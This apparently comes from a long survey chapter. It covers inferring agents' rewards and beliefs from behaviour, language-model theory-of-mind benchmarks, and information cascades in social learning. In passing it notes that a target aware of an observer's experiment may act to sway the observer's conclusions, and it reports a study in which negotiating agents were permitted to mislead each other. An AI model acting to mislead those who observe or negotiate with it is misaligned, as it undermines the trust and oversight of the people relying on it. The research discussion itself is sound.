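Some errors in blue's model of red do little harm. If blue correctly treats red as Boltzmann-rational but has the wrong value for *β*, the reward it infers still ranks every policy correctly. If blue needs to know only which policies are best, red doesn't have to follow the Boltzmann formula, as long as in every state it takes the best action most often and every other action at least occasionally. By contrast, a model that assumes perfect optimality is not robust to any error.

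Other errors are dangerous no matter how small they are. If blue is even slightly wrong about red's discount factor, or about what red's actions do, the distance between the inferred reward and the true one can be 0.5 or more, where the maximum is 1. Skalse and Abate describe rewards that far apart as nearly orthogonal, so you can learn almost nothing about one from the other.

The fork shows how this can happen if *h* is this time −200 at the charger. The altered reward now takes away 180 points for turning into the long corridor and gives 210 for the step from the charger to the ward. With a discount factor of 0.9, the long route is still worth −180 + 0.9 × 210 = 9, so red prefers the short one as before. With a discount factor of 0.91, the long route is worth 11.1, so red prefers it instead. If *h* were larger in magnitude, an even smaller difference in the discount factor would change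 red's choice, and the behaviour doesn't limit how large *h* can be.

This also explains the figure of 0.5. Two rewards can produce the same behaviour at one discount factor and be a distance of 1 apart when judged at another. An observer with the wrong discount factor sees the same behaviour and so infers the same reward for both, which must be at least 0.5 away from one of the two rewards.

The result about what actions do also applies to beliefs. If red has a slightly false belief about the effects of its actions and blue assumes that belief is correct, blue's model of red contains this kind of error.

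Skalse and Abate also show that a tiny error in the observed policy, such as one from a limited sample, can lead an observer to infer a completely wrong reward. They note that the proof relies on rewards so close to zero that the target is nearly indifferent between its actions. An observer could reasonably exclude such rewards.

These are all worst cases over every possible reward function. Few robots would lose 180 points for turning a corner and gain 210 for leaving a charger, and blue will never infer such a reward if it considers only plausible goals, such as delivering and charging. Skalse and Abate cite experiments by Chan and colleagues in which wrong models of behaviour caused large errors, but better models reduced them. In practice, much of the protection comes from the list of plausible goals, which helps only if it includes the true goal. A later section covers what happens when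 many agents with wrong models learn from each other.

### What makes goals or beliefs recoverable

An observer can recover a target's beliefs if it knows the target's rewards. Rawat and Rust describe Anderson and colleagues' (2025) study of professional tennis players. A server wants to win the game, so the researchers could set the reward at 1 for winning and 0 for losing. The server's choice of direction at each score then reveals how they think each kind of serve affects their chance of winning. The researchers also had to restrict the form these beliefs could take, because so many beliefs are possible.

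In the boxes example, suppose the observer knows that both prizes are worth 1 and that *β* is 1. If the agent opens the left box about 65% of the time, the odds of it choosing left are about 1.82 to 1, and the natural logarithm of these odds is 0.6. Under the Boltzmann rule, this logarithm equals the difference in expected value, *q* − (1 − *q*), so *q* is 0.8.

Recovering rewards from known beliefs takes one more piece of information for each state, to fix the free numbers in *h*. Economists often assume that they know the reward for one action in each state. For example, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied people reading serialised fiction and set the reward for stopping to zero. If this strong assumption is wrong, the model can still fit the observed behaviour perfectly but make wrong predictions about anything new, such as a change in prices.

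Instead of making this assumption, an observer can watch the target in a second environment. In the rerouted hospital, *R* and *R*′ predicted different turns, so watching red in both buildings would show which was wrong. Cao and colleagues prove that two environments are enough to determine the reward function up to a constant, as long as the reward is the same in both and actions have sufficiently different effects. Adding a constant to every reward doesn't change the target's choices. With 10 states and 3 actions, the observer has 30 equations for 20 unknowns, one for each state in each environment. If the environments are too similar, the equations are nearly the same, and small errors in the estimated policies cause large errors in the inferred reward.

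Two different discount factors can serve the same purpose. If a patient robot and an impatient one have the same reward function, the differences in their behaviour show which rewards come now and which come later. Rawat and Rust cite a result by Yao and colleagues that the behaviour of agents with different planning horizons can also reveal their discount factors.

A deadline can also help blue infer red's rewards. Suppose red's shift ends at a fixed time and blue knows what each final position is worth to red. On the last step, red has no later steps to plan for, so its choice depends only on the immediate reward and the value of the final position. Cao and colleagues show that comparing these choices with earlier ones can determine the whole reward function up to a constant. This requires that red can reach every state in time, that its actions vary enough in their effects, and that its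 reward function stays the same throughout the shift.

An observer can learn more if it chooses the environments in which the target acts. According to Cao and colleagues, Amin and Singh showed that well-chosen environments can reveal a reward that depends only on the state, except for its scale and an added constant. Opening the boxes was such an experiment, designed to remove the target's uncertainty. But a target that notices the experiment may choose its actions to influence what the observer concludes.

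Sometimes the observer doesn't need the full reward function. Rawat and Rust cite work showing that some predictions about changed environments are the same for every reward function that fits the behaviour. Blue could check whether its prediction is one of these before it looks for more evidence.

### What play reveals when several agents choose

When several agents interact, the best action for each depends on what the others do. Researchers therefore usually assume that the observed agents are in a Nash equilibrium, in which no agent could do better by changing only its own policy. *On Feasible Rewards in Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Freihaut and Ramponi, 2025) shows that observing a single equilibrium reveals little about the agents' goals.

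An observer that sees two hunters go after the stag together every time can conclude that each does at least as well with stag as with hare when the other hunts stag. It learns nothing about what either hunter would get if the other hunted hare. The table shows one hunter's payoffs in the Stag Hunt described earlier and in two other games that Freihaut and Ramponi give. The other hunter's payoffs mirror these.

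| What happens | Stag Hunt | Second game | Third game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both hunt stag | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| This hunter hunts stag, the other hare | −1.2 | 0 | −1 |
| This hunter hunts hare, the other stag | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Both hunt hare | 0 | −1 | −10 |

Hunting stag together is an equilibrium in all three games. But if the other hunter switched to hare, a hunter in the Stag Hunt should switch too, while a hunter in either of the other games should keep hunting stag.

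An observer that knows all the payoffs may still be unable to predict how the agents will play, because a game can have several equilibria. These can differ in value, whereas all optimal policies for a single agent are worth the same. In the Stag Hunt, for example, each hunter gets 1 in one equilibrium and 0 in another. Freihaut and Ramponi therefore judge an inferred policy by how much any agent could gain by deviating from it, instead of comparing its total reward with the best possible.

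They also propose a model in which each agent gets a small reward for acting unpredictably, which leads to choices like those of the Boltzmann rule. They say this makes the equilibrium unique, but in the Stag Hunt that depends on how noisy the hunters' choices are. With *β* = 1 there is a single equilibrium, in which each hunts stag about 45% of the time. With *β* = 10 there is one equilibrium in which both almost always hunt stag and another in which they almost never do.

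An equilibrium also requires each agent to predict the others' behaviour correctly. This is the rational expectations assumption applied to beliefs about other agents, and it fails in many of the cases that matter most here. Suppose one hunter goes after the stag because it wrongly expects the other to join in, and the other hunts hare. An observer that assumes equilibrium has to explain the first hunter's choice by an unusual preference instead of a false belief, and conclude that it likes hunting stag alone at least as much as hunting hare. In fact, the hunter gets −1.2 from hunting stag alone and would have got 0 from hunting hare.

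The two level-1 players in the ten-round Prisoner's Dilemma can mislead an observer in the same way. Their false beliefs about each other keep them cooperating when players in equilibrium would defect. An observer that assumes equilibrium would therefore reject the true payoffs and might conclude that the players care about each other.

The observer can instead treat each agent's expectations of the others as unknown. If it knows the payoffs, it can then learn something about these expectations. For example, a sensible hunter that goes after the stag must be at least 55% confident that the other hunter will too, the threshold given earlier. If the observer knows neither the payoffs nor the expectations, it faces the same trade-off as with the closed boxes. It could separate the payoffs from the expectations by watching the hunter with several partners whose habits the hunter knows well.

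The table lists what an observer can recover under different conditions. Every row except the first assumes that the observer has a correct model of how the target plans.

| What the observer has | What it can recover | What stays open |
|---|---|---|
| The target's complete policy, but no assumption about how it plans | Nothing about its goals | Every reward function fits some planner |
| Behaviour in one environment, and the target's beliefs | For a Boltzmann-rational target, its ranking of policies in that environment | One number per state, which can matter if the environment changes |
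| The same, plus the reward for one action in each state | The whole reward function | Whether the assumed rewards are right |
| The target's rewards | Its beliefs, if they have a sufficiently simple form | Beliefs that don't affect its choices |
| Choices between prizes that the target can see | How it values the prizes | What it believes when it can't see them |
| Behaviour in two sufficiently different environments, or at two discount factors, with known beliefs and the same rewards | The reward function, up to a constant | Little, but errors grow if the two cases are too similar |
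| Behaviour up to a known deadline, with known beliefs and final values | The reward function, up to a constant, if the target can reach every state and its actions vary enough | Rewards that change over time |
| Environments that the observer chooses | A reward that depends only on the state, apart from scale and a constant | Whether the target is acting for the observer's benefit |
| One equilibrium of a game in which each agent always takes the same action | That each agent does at least as well with its action as with any other, given what the others do | Payoffs for everything else |
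| Known payoffs, without assuming equilibrium | Limits on what each agent expects the others to do | The exact expectations, and the reasons for them |

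## How well language-model agents infer each other's mental states

Sometimes an agent's behaviour fits several explanations, and an observer can only guess among them. Language-model agents also make mistakes when the evidence supports only one explanation, and how often they do depends on the kind of test. In most tests, a model reads a story and answers questions about what a character believes or will do next. In a few, the model has to act, and is scored on whether its actions suit what the others know and want. The difference matters for agents that work together, because blue could correctly say that green is about to enter the short corridor and then enter it anyway.

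### The early dispute over stories

In 2023 the psychologist Michal Kosinski argued that theory of mind may have emerged in language models as a by-product of learning language. A research assistant who did not know his hypothesis wrote forty new false-belief tasks, so that the models could not have memorised them, and GPT-4 solved about as many as six-year-olds do. Tomer Ullman replied that the models failed when such stories were changed slightly. In one story, a person finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate". When Ullman made the bag transparent, GPT-3.5 still answered that the person would believe it held chocolate.

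Keller and Eisenmann (2026) review this dispute in *Understanding Large Language Models* and add a later finding by Pi and colleagues that many of the errors came from models failing to infer that people can see into a transparent bag. Stating this explicitly in the story fixed many of those errors.

Another weakness of stories as tests is that their questions give away part of the task. *Mind Your Theory* (Wagner, Alon and colleagues, 2024) divides the task into two steps: deciding whether and how deeply to consider other minds, and then drawing the right inference. A question such as "Where does Anne think Sally will look?" settles the first step. When Wagner and colleagues asked models how many levels of belief the questions in two hard benchmarks required, GPT-4o was almost always right. In live interaction, an agent gets no such question and has to notice for itself that another agent's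 beliefs matter.

### Predicting a partner without responding to it

Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, argue that most benchmarks measure only "literal" theory of mind, the ability to predict what others will do, while practical use depends on "functional" theory of mind, the ability to adapt one's own behaviour to them. They show that language models that can predict others' behaviour may still fail to adapt to it, even though we usually assume that a person who can do the first will also do the second. Their test is a game so simple that little else could explain the failure.

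The model plays 100 rounds of Rock, Paper, Scissors against an opponent that makes the same move every time. A win earns 1 point, a tie 0 and a loss −1. The researchers also asked the model to predict the opponent's moves, and calculated how it would have scored by playing the best reply to each prediction. The last two columns give the points lost per round compared with perfect play.

| Player | Correct predictions | Loss if it had followed its predictions | Actual loss |
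|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 70B | 96.8% | 0.048 | 0.971 |
| Llama-2 70B Chat | 92.1% | 0.119 | 0.857 |
| Mixtral 8x7B Instruct | 96.7% | 0.050 | 0.542 |
| A simple learning program without a language model | 97.4% | 0.039 | 0.083 |

A player that picks at random wins as often as it loses, so it averages 1 point per round less than a player that always wins. Llama-2 70B did hardly better, although it predicted its opponent's moves almost perfectly. Its predictions were wrong in 3.2% of rounds. A wrong prediction loses 1.5 points on average, because it leads to a tie or a loss instead of a win, so wrong predictions account for a loss of only 0.048 points per round.

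In early experiments, the models chose each move in rock-paper-scissors about equally often. This equilibrium strategy makes sense against an unknown opponent but is a poor choice against one who has just played rock fifty times.

The researchers used separate prompts for predictions and moves, so a model may not have made any prediction when it chose its move. This helps explain the failure, but the failure is still relevant to deployment, where agents aren't prompted to predict their partner unless a designer adds that step. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) calls this kind of failure the "knowing-doing gap".

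### From what someone believes to what they will do

Even when a model only answers questions, there can be a gap between its ability to infer a belief and its ability to use it. *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (Saxena, Janzen and Maaß, 2026) compares questions about what a character believes with questions that require using the belief. One of its benchmarks, SimpleToM, asks three questions about each story. For example, if the milk in a sealed carton has gone sour and Ana takes the carton to the till, the model is asked whether Ana knows that the milk is sour, whether she will pay for it or complain, and whether it would be reasonable for her to pay.

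Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, correctly answered 99.4% of the questions about mental states, but only 28.9% of those about behaviour and 26.2% of those about whether the behaviour was reasonable. Each question has two options, so the model's average of 51.5% is close to what guessing would produce, even though it scored far above that on mental states and far below it on the other two types. A model would produce this pattern if it recognised that Ana didn't know about the milk when asked, but predicted her behaviour as if she did.

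Saxena and colleagues tested whether such models lack the ability or merely fail to use it. Reminding Llama of the character's mental state raised its accuracy on behaviour to 63.2%. Adding a few steps of training on an answered question from a similar story to the reminder raised it to 69.7%. Showing the model an answered question without training it raised accuracy on behaviour to 66.0% but lowered accuracy on reasonableness to 14.0%.

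The first scores understated what the model could do, though an improvement after seeing answers does not prove that it already had the knowledge. The gap varied between benchmarks. On OpenToM it was at most 8.5 percentage points for the three models tested, and on DynToM, which covers beliefs that change over time, one model did better on the applied questions.

### Deciding when to ask and when to tell

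*Selective Deficits in LLM Mental Self-Modeling* (Ackerman, 2026) tested the same gap with newer models and real decisions. The model plays a text game with a teammate against two opponents. All four start in a room where players move objects between containers, and some leave before the end. The model then learns which player will have to name the contents of a container. A correct answer earns that player's team a point. Before the answer, the model can ask or tell a player something for a half-point penalty, or pass with no penalty.

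To choose well, the model has to work out who knows what. If its teammate left before someone swapped the ball for a banana, the model should tell the teammate about the swap. If the teammate saw the swap, telling them wastes half a point. If the model itself left while others stayed behind, it should ask, because something may have changed since.

Ackerman tested 28 language models and ten people. Models older than GPT-5 did no better than chance on any task when they had to choose an action immediately. Newer models matched people at tracking what others knew. When models could write out their reasoning first, the best were almost perfect on every task.

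The table shows average accuracy for seven of the more capable models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, when they had to act without reasoning first. (One of the seven is missing from the first column because it did not keep to one-word answers.)

| What the model has to track | Answering a question about it | Acting on it | Acting on it, given a list of who knows what |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether its teammate knows the contents | 95.0% | 89.3% | 98.1% |
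| Whether its teammate's belief is true or false | 99.7% | 64.3% | 97.4% |
| Whether it knows the contents itself | 61.5% | 53.2% | 91.9% |

For the second row, models were asked what their teammate believed was in the container, the same kind of question as in the Sally and Anne story. Claude Opus 4.6 answered correctly every time but chose the right action in only 60% of cases, where guessing between the two plausible actions would give 50%. It often spent points to tell its teammate something the teammate had already seen. The results in the last column rule out misunderstanding of the rules or the points as the explanation, at least for capable models. Seven weaker models improved little on average even with the list.

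In the third row, models that couldn't reason before answering could say what their teammate had missed, but acted as if they themselves had missed nothing. Newer models were no better at this than older ones, though several recent models reached human level when they could reason first. An agent that doesn't recognize what it has missed won't ask a teammate for updates when it should, and will pass on stale information as if it were current.

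Ackerman also found evidence that the successful models track who knows what. Making the other players' knowledge change more often reduced accuracy, while adding irrelevant events had no consistent effect. But all the results come from one game with one set of rules, and the ten human participants were recruited through AI alignment channels and probably paid more attention than most people would.

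### Right answers from the wrong beliefs

A model can also answer a question about one belief correctly while getting related beliefs wrong. *OmniToM* (Bawatneh, Sapkota and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a story in which Alice puts a ball in a box, Bob leaves, and Alice moves the ball to a basket. Asked where Bob will look, a model may correctly answer the box, but also attribute to Bob the belief that Alice thinks the ball is in the basket. Bob didn't see the move, so he should expect Alice to think the ball is still in the box. The mistake would show up only when Bob had to predict what Alice would do.

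OmniToM therefore asks models to list every relevant belief in a story and then label each one, for example by whether it is true and who has access to the information. The best score for listing beliefs was 61.6 out of 100, on a measure that penalises both missing and spurious beliefs. Labelling was easier, with a best accuracy of 86%. In both stages, models had the most trouble working out which characters had learned which facts.

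These scores depend on a reference list that Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote for all 895 stories, after the researchers checked its work against human annotations of 21 other stories. A model could lose marks for a sensible belief that Claude left out.

### Whether predictions and inferences agree

In inverse planning, an observer's predictions of what a target would do determine what the observer should infer from the target's actions. Muchovej, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Show No Coherence Across Different Theory of Mind Tasks*, tested whether GPT-4o's inferences were consistent with its predictions in this way. The test measures only consistency, not whether the model is right about people, so it complements benchmarks that compare models with human answers.

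In their stories, John stands next to a closed box, and a covered basket is fifty steps away. Each holds apples, oranges or both. The researchers varied what John likes, what he believes each container holds and what it really holds, which gives 243 combinations. For each combination, they recorded the probability GPT-4o gave to John choosing the box or the basket. They then asked GPT-4o to infer what John likes or believes from where he went.

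Suppose John believes the box holds apples and the basket holds oranges, and he walks to the basket. Applying Bayes' rule to made-up predictions gives the following.

| What John likes | Predicted probability that he goes to the basket | What the model should infer when he does |
|---|---|---|
| Only oranges | 0.9 | 0.75 |
| Both | 0.2 | 0.17 |
| Only apples | 0.1 | 0.08 |

If the model instead gives a probability of 0.3 that John likes only oranges, its inference does not come from its own predictions.

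GPT-4o's inferences did not correlate positively with the ones its predictions implied, whether it inferred desires, beliefs or both. In a repeat of the test with a logically equivalent story about choosing between a film that starts in 5 minutes and one that starts in 90, the correlation was 0.57 for desires, but only 0.03 for beliefs and 0.13 for both together.

A more lenient test checks only whether the inferred state would have led GPT-4o to predict the action it had seen. In the film story, inferred states passed this test 81–89% of the time, but the test is easy to pass because many combinations of belief and desire lead to the same choice.

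A longer study, *GPT-4o Lacks Core Features of Theory of Mind* (Muchovej, Royka and colleagues, 2026), directly compared GPT-4o's answers to the two stories. Its predictions of actions agreed best with a human-like model in both stories, but the correlation between its predictions in one and the other was only 0.48. The correlation was 0.78 for inferences about beliefs and 0.18 for inferences about desires. The high correlation for beliefs suggests that something does carry over between settings, which qualifies the earlier paper's claim that nothing does.

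Two features of the design probably make GPT-4o look somewhat less consistent than it is. The Bayesian calculation treats all of John's possible desires as equally likely beforehand, so a model that expects most people to like apples would score worse even if its answers were consistent. Waiting an extra 85 minutes for a film is also a greater burden than walking fifty steps, so a consistent model could answer the two stories differently. Neither feature explains the near-zero correlation for beliefs very well. The hybrid Bayesian systems described earlier avoid this kind of inconsistency because they calculate the inference from the predictions.

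### Negotiating with a partner whose preferences are known

In all these tests, the model has no preferences that could interfere with its inferences. *Mind or Message?* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives preferences to two language-model agents, which negotiate an employment offer or a supplier contract. Each negotiation covers five issues, and the agents can settle each issue at one of five levels. Each agent has a private table that divides 100 points among the issues. The researchers wrote the tables, so they know each agent's preferences exactly and can calculate the value of all 3,125 possible deals.

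One issue is compatible: both sides want the same outcome. Another is a direct conflict, two matter more to one side than to the other, which makes a trade possible, and the last matters little to either. Agents held 160 negotiations over 40 such scenarios. In half of them, agents were told to be honest about their priorities, and in the other half they were allowed to mislead.

The agents reached a deal 96.2% of the time, and their conversations read well. But only 0.7% of the deals were efficient, meaning that no other deal would have made one side better off without hurting the other. The average deal lost 20.5% of the value available to the two sides together. On the compatible issue, where neither side had to concede anything, 76.6% of deals missed the best outcome. Choosing at random among the deals acceptable to both sides would have done about as well on that issue and on efficiency,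 though it would have wasted slightly more value overall. Deception explains little of this, because honest negotiations wasted nearly as much value as the others.

To find out what the agents had understood, Li and colleagues had a language model read the fixed transcripts and answer 2,880 sets of questions, nine sets for each side of each negotiation. Eight of the nine asked what the partner wanted. Each version changed one thing about the reader or the partner and kept the partner's offers the same. The table shows how often the reader correctly named the partner's top priority, compared with 20% for guessing.

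| How the researchers presented the transcript | Correct top priority |
|---|---|
| To the negotiator, with its own points table | 51.2% |
| To an outsider with a stake of its own | 53.8% |
| To an outsider whose table matches the partner's | 66.6% |
| To an outsider whose table is the inverse of the partner's | 51.6% |
| With the partner's messages reworded to sound assertive | 52.5% |
| With the partner's messages reworded to sound accommodating | 47.2% |
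| With the partner described as senior | 52.8% |
| With the partner described as junior | 52.8% |

The third and fourth rows test for egocentric projection. Both readers saw the same conversation and differed only in their own preferences, which are no evidence about what the partner said or offered. Yet accuracy was 15 points higher when the reader's preferences matched the partner's. A reader that partly substitutes its own priorities for the partner's will be right more often when the two match, even if it is no better at inference. Changing the partner's tone made a difference of only 5.3 points, and seniority made none, so the reader was not simply swayed by every irrelevant detail.

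In these scenarios the two negotiators always had different top priorities, so a negotiator that projected its own onto the other was always wrong. Projection can be reasonable when an observer knows little about a stranger and people tend to want similar things, because the observer's own wishes are then a weak clue to the stranger's. Li and colleagues also point out that if the characters in a benchmark want much the same things as the model, projection will look like theory of mind.

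The reader's average confidence was only slightly higher when it identified the top priority correctly (0.537) than when it did not (0.520), so confidence was little help in detecting its mistakes.

The ninth set of questions asked each agent what its partner believed it wanted. The answer matched the partner's stated belief 72.5% of the time, although that belief was correct only 51.2% of the time. Li and colleagues conclude that both the belief and the guess about it come from the conversation, which both sides can read, and not from a separate model of what the partner privately wants. If an agent talks a lot about delivery dates, both sides may conclude that delivery dates matter most to it, even if its table shows otherwise.

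The agents also overestimated how well their partners understood them. In 68.8% of cases, an agent thought that its partner had identified its true top priority, but the partner had done so in only 51.2%. David made the same error when he assumed that Sarah knew where he wanted his book, and so saw hostility in her moving it.

Some of the 72.5% agreement may come from repeated mistakes, because a single language model answered every question for both sides using the same transcript. The 51.2% is also hard to judge, because the researchers don't report how well an ideal reader could do. Some conversations may never have revealed the top priority, especially when the agents could mislead. Neither problem affects the comparison between the two outsiders, which is why projection is the study's best-supported result. Projection also appeared regardless of which model family negotiated for which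 side.

Still, the study is a preprint that covers two unnamed model families and only conversations between two agents. It offers little evidence that reading a partner more accurately leads to better deals. Agents wasted 20.0% of the available value in negotiations with above-average accuracy, compared with 21.3% in the rest.

### Adding a theory-of-mind module

If agents know more about each other than they use, one remedy is to make them write down, before acting, what they expect the others to do. Kostka and Chudziak tried this in *Evaluating Theory of Mind and Internal Beliefs in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), with three agents that deliver food, medicine and security to the districts of a simulated city. Districts lose health when they run short of supplies. Agents share messages, and each can move to a neighbouring district or drop off supplies.

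The researchers compared four versions of the agents. The first had no additions. The second wrote a private section about the other agents' likely plans. The third wrote down its own beliefs about the city, and a logic program checked them for contradictions. The fourth had both additions.

The additions did not reliably help. GPT-4o kept the districts healthy in every version, so it had little room to improve. Llama 3.1 8B did best with only the section about other agents, and worse when it also had to record its own beliefs. GPT-3.5 Turbo improved with both. Weaker models often predicted the other agents wrongly and then coordinated around those predictions.

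The experiment had only seven turns per agent and no significance tests, so the differences between versions may partly be noise. Its results are also compatible with the gains from Saxena and colleagues' reminders, which pointed the model to the character's mental state in a short story. These agents had to work out their partners' plans for themselves, and writing down a guess does not make it more accurate.

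### Which models the results cover

| Study | Models tested |
|---|---|
| Riemer and colleagues | Open models, including Llama-2, Falcon 40B and Mixtral |
| Saxena and colleagues | Qwen-2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and GPT-oss-20B |
| Muchovej and colleagues | GPT-4o, in a version from May 2024 |
| Kostka and Chudziak | GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.1 8B and Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
| Ackerman | 28 models, up to the Claude 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 series |
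| Li and colleagues | Two model families, not named |

None of the named models is among the strongest available in October 2026. Most are small or more than two years old, so their poor results are weak evidence of how a current flagship would perform. Ackerman's results are the best indication of the trend because they cover nearly two years of releases on the same tasks. They suggest that failures to act on another agent's beliefs quickly become less common as models improve, and almost disappear when the best models reason before acting. Nobody has yet shown the same for egocentric projection, which must be tested by giving the model a goal that its partner does not share.

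## How a wrong model of other agents distorts learning from their actions

When an observer misreads a target and acts on its mistake, other agents may be watching and drawing conclusions from what it does. In what economists call social learning, each agent has some private evidence and tries to infer other agents' evidence from their choices. Green was doing this when it followed blue into the long corridor, and its inference depended on a model of how blue makes decisions. If a group of agents have a wrong model of each other, they can become certain of something false even if every agent reasons carefully from that model.

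### How an information cascade starts

Banerjee (1992) and Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch (1992) showed that social learning can fail even when everyone's model is right. Suppose the hospital has an east and a west corridor of equal length, and builders have blocked one of them, with either equally likely to be blocked. Robots arrive one at a time. Each has a sensor that correctly identifies the clear corridor 70% of the time, independently of the other sensors. Each robot sees which corridor every earlier robot took, but not their sensor readings or whether they got through. It takes the corridor that is more likely to be clear, and tosses a coin if both are equally likely.

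1. Robot 1 has only its sensor, so it follows it. If it goes east, the odds that east is clear are 0.7 to 0.3, or 2.33 to 1.
2. Robot 2 goes east if its own sensor agrees. If its sensor says west, the two readings cancel and it tosses a coin. It therefore goes east with probability 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.85 if east is clear, and 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.65 if east is blocked. Seeing it go east multiplies the odds by 0.85/0.65, or 1.31.
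3. After two robots have gone east, the odds are 2.33 × 1.31 = 3.05 to 1, which is a probability of 75%. If robot 3's sensor says west, the odds fall to 1.31 to 1. They still favour east, so robot 3 goes east against its own sensor.
4. Robot 4 knows that robot 3 would have gone east whatever its sensor reported, so robot 3's choice tells it nothing new. Robot 4 is in the same position as robot 3 and also copies, and so does every robot after it.

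This is an information cascade, in which agents rationally copy earlier choices and ignore their own evidence, so later choices add no new information. If the first two robots choose differently, their readings cancel and robot 3 is in the same position as the first robot.

If east is clear, the first two robots both go east with probability 0.7 × 0.85 = 0.595 and both go west with probability 0.3 × 0.65 = 0.195. Otherwise they split, and the same probabilities apply to the next pair. A cascade therefore leads a group to the blocked corridor with probability 0.195/(0.595 + 0.195), or about 25%.

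A larger group does no better. If ten robots pooled their sensor readings and went with the majority, they would be wrong about 10% of the time, and a hundred robots would be wrong less than once in 10,000 times. The robots in a cascade collectively have the same evidence, but after the first few robots, their choices no longer reveal it.

### Counting copies as evidence

An observer that accounts for copying stays 75% confident in east however many robots follow. If it instead assumes that each robot goes where its own sensor points, it multiplies the odds of east by 2.33 for every robot it sees, and after ten robots the odds reach 4,784 to 1.

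| Robots that have all gone east | Confidence of an observer that allows for copying | Confidence of an observer that treats every choice as independent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 70% |
| 2 | 75% | 84% |
| 3 | 75% | 93% |
| 5 | 75% | 98.6% |
| 10 | 75% | 99.98% |

*Learning to Unlearn* (Fedyaeva, Lukyanov and Tollié, 2025) describes the same contrast in a model with a slightly different rule for ties. Once a cascade starts, a correct observer's log-odds stop changing, while a naive observer's keep growing by a fixed amount with each copied choice.

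The naive observer may be right that robot 7 believes east is clear, but it is wrong about why. It assumes that robot 7's sensor indicated east, when robot 7 was relying on its beliefs about the sensor readings of robots 1 and 2. The observer therefore has a false higher-order belief, because it is wrong about what robot 7 believes about the other robots' evidence. Green made this mistake when it assumed that blue had seen an obstruction.

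In this simple game, naive robots make the same choices as correct ones. Both follow their own sensors until one corridor has a lead of two, and both copy after that. Their difference in confidence only affects their choices when better evidence arrives. Suppose an eleventh robot has a camera that is right 90% of the time and shows a blockage in the east corridor. A robot that allows for copying divides its odds of 3.05 by 9, concludes that east is only 25% likely to be clear, and goes west, which breaks the cascade. A naive robot divides its odds of 4,784 by 9, remains 99.8% confident that east is clear, and goes east.

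Learning to allow for copying is not enough to break a cascade. A robot with an ordinary 70% sensor would still go east after correcting its confidence from 99.98% to 75%. The results of Fedyaeva and colleagues imply that correcting for copying changes an agent's choice only if the history then favours the other option or is weak enough for the agent's own evidence to outweigh it.

Cascades of this kind also depend on a limit to how strong the sensors' evidence can be. In 2000, Smith and Sørensen showed that if private evidence is occasionally strong enough to outweigh any amount of earlier agreement, all but finitely many agents choose correctly, because someone eventually receives evidence that overturns a mistaken consensus. This result assumes that the agents understand each other correctly.

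It also assumes that their sensors work. Huang (2026), in *Learning About Informativeness*, asks whether an observer who sees only the robots' choices can eventually tell if this is true. Suppose working sensors' readings average +1 if east is clear and −1 if it is blocked, with a variance of 1, while broken sensors' readings average 0 either way. If the broken sensors' readings vary more than the working ones', extreme readings keep disrupting any consensus, and the observer learns that the sensors are broken. If they vary less, the robots can settle on one corridor by copying choices that were based on noise, and then the observer never finds out whether their agreement is based on any evidence.

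### How a one-point error can destroy learning

Agents rarely know exactly what others want. *Misinterpreting Others and the Fragility of Social Learning* (Frick, Iijima and Ishii, 2020) studies what happens when they are slightly wrong. In its model, a very large population wants to learn a number, such as the quality of a product. Each agent receives one private signal at the start. In every later period, each agent chooses one of two actions and sees the action of one randomly chosen agent. Agents' choices depend on their preferences as well as their beliefs, and they never find out how well their choices turned out. If the agents know how preferences are distributed in the population, almost all of them learn the true number.

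A simplified example with made-up figures shows how this can fail. Robots decide each day whether to use a new lift, whose quality lies between 0 and 1. Some like lifts more than others. If every robot were certain that the quality was *ω*, 20% + 60% × *ω* of them would use the lift. But the robots slightly overestimate how many of them like lifts, and expect 21% + 60% × *ω*. Each robot learns what share of robots used the lift the previous day and assumes that the other robots already knew its quality.

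Suppose the true quality is 0.9 and the robots start out believing this. They expect 75% to use the lift, but only 74% do. They infer that the quality is 0.883 and lower their estimate to match. This makes the lift less attractive, and the next day only 73% use it. The robots treat this as more evidence of low quality and lower their estimate to 0.867. Their estimate falls by the same amount every day until, after 54 days, they all believe that the lift is useless. They would have reached the same conclusion whatever its true quality.

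If the 74% had come from outsiders who knew the lift's quality and never changed their minds, the robots' estimate would have stopped at 0.883. Frick and colleagues make the same comparison with a single agent that learns from an outside source, where a small misperception causes only a small error. When agents learn from each other, the error changes everyone's choices, which then look like new evidence.

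Beliefs can settle at a quality between the two extremes only if the share of robots that use the lift matches the share they expect. Suppose the robots know the average preference but slightly underestimate how much preferences vary, and so expect a share of 19% + 62% × *ω*. This equals the actual share only at *ω* = 0.5, so they end up certain that the quality is 0.5. The matching condition does not depend on the true quality. Frick and colleagues call such learning "decoupled" from the truth. Over time, agents rely less on their initial private signals and more on each other's behaviour, which depends on the truth only through what others believe.

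The paper's first theorem shows in general that, for any state and any error bound, however small, some misperception of preferences within that bound makes almost everyone certain of that state, whatever the truth is. Most misperceptions are less destructive. The second theorem, which covers a broad class of smooth distributions, shows that the possible truths divide into a finite number of ranges, and that everyone becomes certain of the same value wherever the truth lies within a range. For example, the group might correctly distinguish a good lift from a bad one but not from an excellent one.

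The third theorem shows that learning is less fragile when there are fewer possibilities to distinguish. Suppose the lift's quality can only be 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1. Robots that believe it is 0.9 still see 74% when they expected 75%, but the next level down would predict 69%, so they keep believing 0.9. If the levels are 0.01 apart, a lower one fits better and their belief starts to fall. For any finite number of possibilities, the group can tolerate some misperception, but the tolerable amount shrinks towards zero as the number of possibilities grows.

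Egocentric projection can cause this kind of misperception, because an agent that assumes others share its preferences will misjudge how varied the population is.

### Why some groups tolerate small errors

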